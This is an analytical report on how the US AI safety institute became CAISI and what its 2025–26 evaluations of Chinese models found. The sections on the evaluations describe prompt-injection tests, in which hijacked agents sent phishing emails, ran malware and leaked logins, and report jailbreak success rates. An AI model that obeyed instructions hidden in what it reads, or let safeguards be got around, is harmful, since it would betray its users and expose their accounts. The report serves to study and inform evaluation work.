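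On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the institute was therefore "gutted". The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) gave a similar figure, up to roughly 500. It added that some employees had been told verbally to expect dismissal, but that officials had not made a final decision on the scope of the cuts. Fortune (2025) concluded a day later that the institute was "effectively done for". NIST had about 3,400 employees, so the planned cuts would have removed about one in seven.

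On 3 March, NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the number forecast. Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handled the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing, and none were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). Like the forecasts, these numbers came from unnamed sources, but they described dismissals that had already happened, and Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals.

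By then a federal court in California had ruled that the personnel office had no authority to order other agencies to fire people. The day after the dismissals, the office revised its memo to clarify that it was not ordering agencies to fire anyone. Formally, therefore, the Commerce Department decided whom to dismiss, and it kept the institute's researchers, at least in this round. Ball wrote later that month that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition".

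NIST continued to shrink. More than 700 people left during 2025, only about 80 of them after accepting the administration's offer of several months' pay to resign (APS News (2026)). The total equals about a fifth of the February workforce, but it covers all of NIST and every kind of departure, and does not subtract new hires.

None of these reports gives a number for the institute itself. It lost its director, and it probably lost some researchers, since a year of threatened dismissals would encourage anyone with a good company offer to leave. But the claim that the administration gutted the institute in early 2025 rests on forecasts that turned out to be wrong, at least for March.

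### The new name and the new list of tasks

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, who had succeeded Raimondo as Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become CAISI and remain inside NIST. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists CAISI's new tasks. The table compares them with what the department and the institute set out in 2023 and 2024.

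| Area | US AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models | Guidelines on security, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards | Continued, with less emphasis on safety |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not listed | Dropped |
| Outside researchers | Testing environments, and work with universities and civil society | Agreements with private developers and evaluators | Mostly dropped |
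| Model testing | Evaluations to find and reduce safety risks | Evaluations of national security risks, especially cyber, biological and chemical | Continued, but narrower |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers | Continued |
| Foreign models | Not listed | Tests of rivals' models for capabilities, security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
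| International work | Cooperation with allied institutes | Opposing burdensome foreign regulation and seeking US dominance of standards | Changed in purpose |
| Other agencies | Coordination across government | Joint work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Continued, and more specific |

Lutnick presented the change as an end to "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. This poorly described the institute's work. Its agreements were voluntary, it had no regulatory powers, and its published tests covered hacking, biology, software and safeguards. Ball, who strongly disliked much of Biden's AI policy, had not found a single document from the institute that he would call "woke". He thought that NIST was more concerned with bias and misinformation, and that people in Washington had confused it with the institute. Biden's order had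 imposed some binding duties on companies, including having to share test results with the government, but Trump had already revoked the order.

The phrase "demonstrable risks" may have narrowed the institute's work the most. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which US AISI would have wanted to test anyway. He did not list the risk that people lose control of an AI system. CAISI was to look for covert, malicious behaviour in the models of America's adversaries, but was given no matching task for American ones. The 2024 tests had also measured how well models could help to develop AI, which matters to people who worry about AI systems improving themselves. Lutnick's wording doesn't forbid any of this work, but a manager with a small budget would have good reason to put it last. The UK institute, renamed four months earlier, kept loss of control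 within its remit.

CAISI's new international role could also make its tests less persuasive abroad. A foreign company choosing between an American and a Chinese model may hesitate to rely on a body whose other tasks include promoting American standards. Even if the tests are sound, CAISI would have to publish enough detail for sceptics to check them.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI considerably more to do. The Institute for Progress (IFP) grouped the tasks in the plan and in Lutnick's announcement into four kinds of work: bringing frontier AI expertise into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress and testing new models continuously, and sharing the results with industry and with standards bodies abroad.

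Several of these tasks went beyond the June list. CAISI was to recruit leading researchers, run hackathons, and work with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on problems such as understanding how models work internally and keeping them under control. This brought back some research on control, though only as a collaboration. CAISI was also to help the Department of Homeland Security and the White House's cyber office set up a centre where power companies, banks and other operators of critical infrastructure could report AI-enabled attacks, so that others could protect themselves. Other tasks included adding AI to industry's plans for responding to security incidents and protecting American companies' AI secrets.

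All of this depended on the administration's goodwill. IFP notes that the plan said agencies "should" do these things, not that they "shall", so it created no legal duty. IFP also estimates that the plan did not come with enough money to do them all.

### Gutted, or saved by a change of name?

Some observers thought the new name marked a real change of direction. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a move from a vision of AI governance concerned with long-term risks and public accountability to one that put innovation, speed and international competition first. Others were relieved. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

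The strongest evidence of continuity is the institute's access to models. Lutnick did not say in his statement whether the 2024 agreements would carry over, but both OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with CAISI in September 2025. Neither company was bound to cooperate, so their decision to continue after the change of government suggests that they found the tests useful or thought it wise to stay on good terms with the administration.

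There is also good evidence that the work continued. Hacking and biology were central to both the 2024 tests and the new list, and the demand for closer work with security agencies extended what US AISI had begun with o1. The evidence that the same people stayed is weaker. The technical staff kept their jobs in the March dismissals, but it is unclear how many of those who tested Claude and o1 were still there at the end of the year.

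Carvao is right that the stated purpose changed. It no longer included content authentication, and competition over standards replaced cooperation with allies. But what the testers can do matters more than the purposes listed in a press release, and CAISI could still test an unreleased American model for dangerous abilities. On balance, the administration kept most of the testing function and narrowed the mandate around it. Little was lost for people worried mainly about hackers and weapons, but those worried mainly about losing control of AI had more reason for concern, because work on that risk now depended on how broadly CAISI's leaders interpreted their instructions.

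The new name may even have helped the institute survive. The administration had promised to repeal Biden's AI policy and would have found it awkward to keep an institute so closely identified with him. Having "standards" and "innovation" in the name made it easier to keep.

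## The US centre's evaluations of Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to test frontier models from China and publish the results, and CAISI did so at least five times between September 2025 and July 2026. These evaluations are a good test of the claim that government expertise is useful even to people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. CAISI mostly measured how capable the models were, what they cost, how easily an attacker could misdirect them, and how they responded to questions about Chinese politics. A bank choosing software or a trade official would want this information regardless of their views on catastrophic risk.

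### DeepSeek in September 2025

The first evaluation, published on 30 September 2025, covered DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

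The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In December CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, alongside scores for most of the same models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best US model | gpt-oss (US, open-weight) | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
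|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 trailed the best American model on all eight benchmarks, but it beat gpt-oss on six and lost only on the two hacking tests. Gpt-oss was the only American model in the group that a company could download and run on its own machines. For a buyer who wanted to do that, DeepSeek was often the stronger choice, though this is hard to tell from NIST's headline.

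CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of doing its user's task. In earlier tests of an Anthropic model, NIST had used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, messaging and banking software. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

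Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent receives ten hostile emails a year, that each successful hijacking costs $50,000, and that an agent built on an American model is hijacked by 1% of the emails. The expected loss is $5,000 a year with the American model and $60,000 with R1-0528, which is hijacked 12 times as often, so R1-0528 is worth using only if it saves the company more than $55,000 a year in other ways. If the American model's rate is 0.01%, the difference is only $550. A buyer therefore needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio of 12 in NIST's summary.

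To test for misuse, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. In the political test, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 questions, according to the security technology site iHLS.

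CAISI found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. This surprised people who thought of DeepSeek as the cheap option. The comparison measures the cost of completing tasks, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many more tokens on each task.

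### Why open weights suit a government tester

All these Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the trained parameters), so CAISI does not have to ask them for access. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, without using the developers' online services.

This removes the main weakness of voluntary access. The developer also never sees the test questions, so it cannot train its next model on them. The testers' copy of the model stays the same, whereas a company can alter a model behind an online service at any time. Outside researchers can download the same files and check the results, at least on public benchmarks.

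But the testers have to set the model up properly, and a mistake could make it look weaker than it is. CAISI guarded against this by using the developers' recommended settings and first reproducing some of the scores the developers reported. On mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, because the model scored 5–10% lower without it.

CAISI runs the weights privately, and warns that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security. Its results therefore apply to a model that a company hosts for its own use, and are little guide to the DeepSeek app, whose users send their data to servers in China. Also, CAISI can usually test an open-weight model only after its public release, when it is too late to ask the developer for better safeguards.

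### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month lag

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and estimated that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months.

To get this figure, CAISI treated the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions, a method it borrowed from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

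p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results of 35 models, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance (odds of 10^(460/400), or about 14 to 1). V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

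DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months old. The individual scores help to explain the difference.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
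| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro was close to the American models on the last three benchmarks, which are public, and well behind on the first three. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not published it, and the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used is not public either. The gap may have arisen because V4 Pro was trained on public questions or because DeepSeek tuned it to familiar tests. Alternatively, V4 Pro may be weaker at long practical tasks, which also feature in the first group. Public mathematics tests have also become so easy for the leading models that their scores barely differ. CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good answer to the suspicion that it chose tests on which the Chinese model would do badly.

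The method sums up each model's ability in one number, so the eight-month lag is an average over fields in which V4 Pro's performance varied widely. A company would hardly notice a lag if it wanted help with mathematics, but would notice it at once if it wanted an agent to rewrite old software.

The cost comparison reversed the previous year's result. CAISI looked for an American model that was neither much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor much more expensive per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

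The listed prices explain part of that range. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output for V4 Pro, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. For input that the model had recently read and stored, DeepSeek charged 1.45 cents per million tokens and OpenAI 7.5 cents. A task with 100,000 tokens of new input and 50,000 of output would therefore cost about 35 cents on V4 Pro and 30 cents on GPT-5.4 mini. If an agent also had to reread two million stored tokens, the costs would be about 38 and 45 cents. The number of tokens each model uses will also vary, so a buyer would need to try both on its own work.

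### GLM-5.2 and the Kimi models

CAISI published two more evaluations in July 2026, although *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) had described an order in June to stop publishing such reports.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. Its overall ability matched that of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between those of two newer Anthropic models.

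GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the most effective one for each model and situation, as a real attacker would. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

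GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, with or without a jailbreak. But when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, it never refused. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. These safeguards matter less than they would in a closed model, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals out.

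Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later, before the company had released the weights. The two institutes could run only a few of their tests because of how the model was hosted, which shows that testing is much easier with a downloaded copy. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released the weights.

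Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI had used to test Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its average is about the same as Opus 4.6's, which suggests a lag of around five months in this kind of hacking. It did much worse at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into usable attacks. The best American models gained full control of the targeted software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

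Of the findings, this one matters most to people who worry about serious harm. It is also useful to a company that has never thought about catastrophe but has a small, poorly defended network, because a model that anyone can download completed an attack on that kind of network.

### The dispute over neutrality

The Commerce Department's announcement of the first evaluation was easy to criticise. Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the evaluation a comparison of "American vs adversary AI", said that American AI "dominates", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was far more modest in its disclaimers. According to MeriTalk, a site that covers government technology, the centre wrote that it was not asserting that any model was better than another, and that its measurements had methodological limitations. But many readers will have learned of the tests through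 Lutnick's description. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to the report itself.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes open models with their refusals removed, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points are about method:

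- Nobody outside can reproduce results from CAISI's private benchmarks.
- CAISI did not include open American and European models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models in general.
- It tested Chinese models for Chinese bias but did not test American models for American bias.
- It counted downloads of the weights as evidence of a growing risk, although a model running on a company's own computer sends nothing to China.

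The first point is true, but private questions are also the best protection against a model that has memorised the answers, and CAISI used public benchmarks too. The second is partly mistaken, because gpt-oss is an open American model, though a wider selection would still have been more informative about security. The third seems fair, because buyers can learn about one kind of slant from a test that covers only the Chinese government's narratives, but they cannot learn which model is the most even-handed.

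On the fourth point, Hartford is right that where the servers are is a separate issue from how good the model is. He also says that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware, and NIST's summary does not claim any. But watching network traffic, as he suggests users do, would detect a model that sends data out, not one that an attacker can hijack through an email, which is a risk wherever the model runs.

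The GLM-5.2 assessment shows a further problem with the comparison of safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on and the Chinese models without any, because that is how each would normally reach a customer. This is reasonable for a company that will use the model as it comes. But a company can add its own filter to an open-weight model, as Hartford recommends, and CAISI's figures do not show how safe the combination would be.

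An article carried by CryptoRank separately criticised CAISI's 2025 cost result for using the prices of online services, although users can install DeepSeek's models themselves. It also cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which said that DeepSeek had just released newer versions with the same performance at less than half the price. For work that cost $100 with V3.1, GPT-5-mini would have cost $65 on CAISI's figures, and the newer DeepSeek versions less than $50. The finding may therefore have been out of date when CAISI published it. This was bad luck more than bias, but "DeepSeek models cost more" was a poor choice for a headline when prices were changing so fast.

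The V4 Pro evaluation caused a smaller argument. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap between the US and China, and noted that Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant one. It also said CAISI probably has a political agenda. In its text, CAISI claims only that American models tend to lead by about eight months, which is compatible with either a widening or a constant gap.

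The best evidence that the testers were honest is that they published results their minister would not have wanted. CAISI said that V4 Pro was cheaper than its American rival on most benchmarks, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model available, and that no public attack had hijacked it. The later evaluations also have plainer titles and don't quote ministers. On balance, the measurements look sound, though the presentation in 2025 was slanted.

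### What other testers found

Other people have tested some of the same models or closely related ones, and their results mostly point in the same direction as CAISI's. Enkrypt AI's earlier report on R1 supports CAISI's findings on misuse. On censorship, CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, describes a 2026 study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that tested nine models on 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models refused to answer 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%.

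CAISI later found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it was asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. An American company serving English-speaking customers would therefore have less to worry about than one publishing in Chinese.

Jailbreaking results vary too much for any general statement about Chinese models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 9.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures are not comparable with CAISI's 94% for R1-0528, because the attacks and questions were different. But they show that two similarly named models from the same company can differ nearly fivefold. A buyer needs a test of the model and version on offer, and a government that wants to help has to keep testing new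 ones.

Private evaluators can do much of this work, and may well compare prices faster than CAISI. CAISI's contribution is clearest where it has unpublished tests, such as PortBench, or experience measuring hacking ability. It also compared hijacking, misuse, cost and ability in the same set of models, so a buyer doesn't have to piece the answers together from several sources.

### Who has used the results

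Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited two of the DeepSeek evaluations in a letter to the White House in June 2026. Budd (2026) argued that publishing the security flaws lets developers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". This argument for the evaluations does not depend on any risk of catastrophe. However, Budd was describing what the results make possible, and he did not name a firm that had changed its plans.

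Another likely use of the evaluations is federal purchasing. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, evaluate AI products (NIST). The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek out of their systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. CAISI's findings would support such an order, but so would an objection to sending government data to China.

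*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of jailbreaks, hijacking and other risks within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. That seems too little time for much more than automated tests. CAISI took a week to assess Kimi K3 and covered only hacking, while its fuller report on GLM-5.2 took at least three weeks.

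In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation and called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms already use the models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may miss some of the ways the models behave differently. If so, the chairmen could treat CAISI's evaluations as evidence against a Chinese model but not as reassurance about it.

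The companies they investigated had judged the trade-offs differently. Airbnb has used Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding software on one of Moonshot's. A similar company could read CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, decide that a lower bill justified an eight-month lag, and buy the Chinese model with a clearer idea of what it was getting.

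## The US centre in 2026: directors, unpublished results and the White House

### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

While CAISI was testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the government was much more worried about an American model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced it on 7 April and given it to only about 40 organisations, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Until then the Trump administration had mostly opposed government involvement in AI development. Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026) and ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) both treat Mythos as the likely reason the administration changed course.

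The administration was badly placed to respond. In February the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Yet by April the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, was reportedly using Mythos Preview. The White House had also just lost its main AI adviser, David Sacks. ABC Color reports that after he left in March, chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took on leading roles.

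The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, was in worse shape. It had lost about a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and had lacked a Senate-confirmed head since Trump took office. The White House wanted to cut its budget by about another $700 million.

Governments also depended on Anthropic's goodwill for access to the model. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, three of America's closest intelligence partners, got access only in early June, about eight weeks after the announcement, according to *Noteworthy* (2026), a set of expert comments from the Center for a New American Security.

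CAISI was one of the few parts of the government that already had working arrangements with AI companies. It extended them to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Chris Fall, who had been its director for only a couple of weeks, said that independent and rigorous measurement was essential for understanding frontier AI and what it means for national security.

### Three heads in four months

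The Commerce Department had first chosen Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. It replaced him with Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said that the department had decided to move in a different direction. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic.

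The two accounts are compatible, since the department gave no reason and the Post supplied one. The Post's explanation is plausible, given the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. If it is right, it is bad for recruitment. Few people know how to get the best performance out of a frontier model, and many of them learned how at a frontier company. The UK institute built its early reputation by hiring from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An American candidate with a similar background now has to wonder whether their former employer will be the next to fall out of favour. A director who tests a former employer's models raises a legitimate concern, but the government could deal with most of it by having the director sell any shares and stay out of those tests.

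Fall was an experienced manager of government science. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, before becoming an adviser at the Commerce Department (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 20 July the department confirmed that he was resigning as director after three months.

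A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended Fall's appointment to be temporary. This is hard to reconcile with the department's April statement, quoted by Mitchell, in which it called him "the next Director" and credited him with the leadership needed to keep America ahead in evaluating frontier models. Officials may have agreed privately on a short stay, but they did not mention it in the statement.

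Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. He had been sworn in as head of NIST three weeks earlier and was still learning to run that agency. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. There was still none on 8 November, sixteen weeks later, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

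The same story says that the centre has "experienced departures", without giving a number. There is better evidence of departures among the officials who might have used its work. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, planned to leave by the end of June. It reports that Thomas Lind, the head of policy for the National Cyber Director, also planned to leave, but gives no date.

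Testers can work for a while without a permanent director. The centre published one assessment three days before Fall's resignation became public and another three days after. But a testing body with no legal power to demand models needs someone to negotiate with companies and defend it inside the government. A part-time head who also runs a large agency will find both difficult.

### Executive Order 14409

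On 2 June, between Fall's appointment and his resignation, Trump signed an executive order that set up a second system for testing AI models. It concerns only models with advanced hacking ability, and works as follows:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and to set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
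2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building reaches that level. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important systems.

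The order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not immediately before its public release as is often said, so the public might have to wait longer. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, advises companies to plan for such delays. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which some companies thought too long. Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to withdraw that draft at the last minute.

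The order also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would share the work of finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

| | CAISI's voluntary agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, after consulting Commerce and others |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
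| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who decides on release | The developer | The developer |
| What the public learns | Whatever CAISI publishes | Nothing by default, since the process is classified |

The case for the NSA's role is reasonable, because the agency knows more about hacking than almost anyone and has the facilities to handle unrepaired flaws. The case for the Treasury is weaker. The department understands threats to banks, but the Brennan Center thinks it lacks the expertise to lead the government's whole response.

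The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, only a right to be consulted. Daniel Remler of CNAS calls it "a mystery" that CAISI was not at least a joint leader, given its experience. He also doubts that foreign buyers will find an intelligence agency's judgement reassuring.

James Sanders, another of the CNAS commentators, points out that the order leaves out biological risks and applies only to models that a company plans to release. Someone worried about AI systems that speed up AI research will be most concerned about models that companies use internally. Sanders thinks the order could even push companies to keep more of their use internal.

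He also says that more and more models will cross a fixed threshold, while one that rises with the best models will stop covering abilities that are still dangerous. If the NSA had fixed the threshold at the ability of Mythos Preview in April, open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have reached it between August and November, based on UK AISI's estimate that they trail the best closed models by four to seven months. A 30-day review can do little about a model once its developer has published it.

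Judging by UK AISI's 2024 plan, thirty days is probably long enough for most of the testing. Fixing the weaknesses it reveals could take much longer. The order does not specify what happens if the government and the developer still disagree after thirty days, and the developer seems free to release the model anyway.

The order states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, but in practice a company might hesitate to refuse to take part. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that does refuse could find it harder to win government contracts. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic had already shown how the administration could respond to a refusal.

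### An export order without a known test behind it

The government used much stronger powers ten days later. In the second week of June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used its existing authority over exports of sensitive technology to order the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals.

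The reason was apparently a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. Amazon had told Bessent it was concerned about the safety of Anthropic's models, according to Axios. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the letter, and Anthropic took both models down. Axios thought Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other companies.

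This did not legally contradict the promise in Trump's order, because the promise limits only what the order itself authorises. The distinction matters little to a company deciding whether to release a model.

In this episode officials had ample power to act, but neither Axios nor the Brennan Center describes a government test behind the decision. The usual worry about CAISI is the opposite, that it can find a danger but has no power to act on it. Axios reports that Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington around that time, so his staff may have given advice. But the classified process did not yet exist, and a competing company's complaint is weak evidence.

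Testers could also have helped to answer this question quickly by trying the reported method, measuring how much it helped an attacker, and checking whether it worked on other companies' models. If it worked on all of them, restricting one company's models would have done little for security. CAISI and the export bureau belong to the same department, so neither distance nor legal barriers should have prevented such testing.

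At least some foreigners had access to Mythos 5 again by late July, when UK AISI was running it. But the ban may have had lasting effects on trust. Hickok (2026) argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that foreign businesses will hesitate to rely on models that the American government can cut off overnight.

### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. Concern was growing at the time that people could use models such as Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop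 biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but CAISI's publications since then mostly fit its account, with two exceptions. The centre finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the assessment on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). On 23 July UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and they updated the assessment on 12 August. NIST's list of AI news in mid-November showed no later evaluation, and in late November the centre's own page still featured GLM-5.2 as its latest evaluation.

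Both exceptions concern Chinese models that their developers were publishing anyway. Officials may have exempted such models because American businesses needed the warning, or because American models came out ahead in the results. They may also have applied the pause loosely. If the pause was to last only until the order was implemented, it could have ended soon after 1 August, when the 60 days for setting up the classified process ran out.

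The instruction removed less from public view than it might seem, because CAISI had never published most of its work. NIST said in May that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then the centre and its predecessor had published about five full evaluations: two of American models in 2024, and three of Chinese models between September 2025 and 1 May 2026. If each report counts as one evaluation, the public had seen about one in eight, though news reports often imply that all of them are public.

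This is partly because access is voluntary, and a company is more willing to share an unreleased model if the testers won't announce its flaws to competitors. Before June, however, the centre could choose to publish when it thought the public would benefit.

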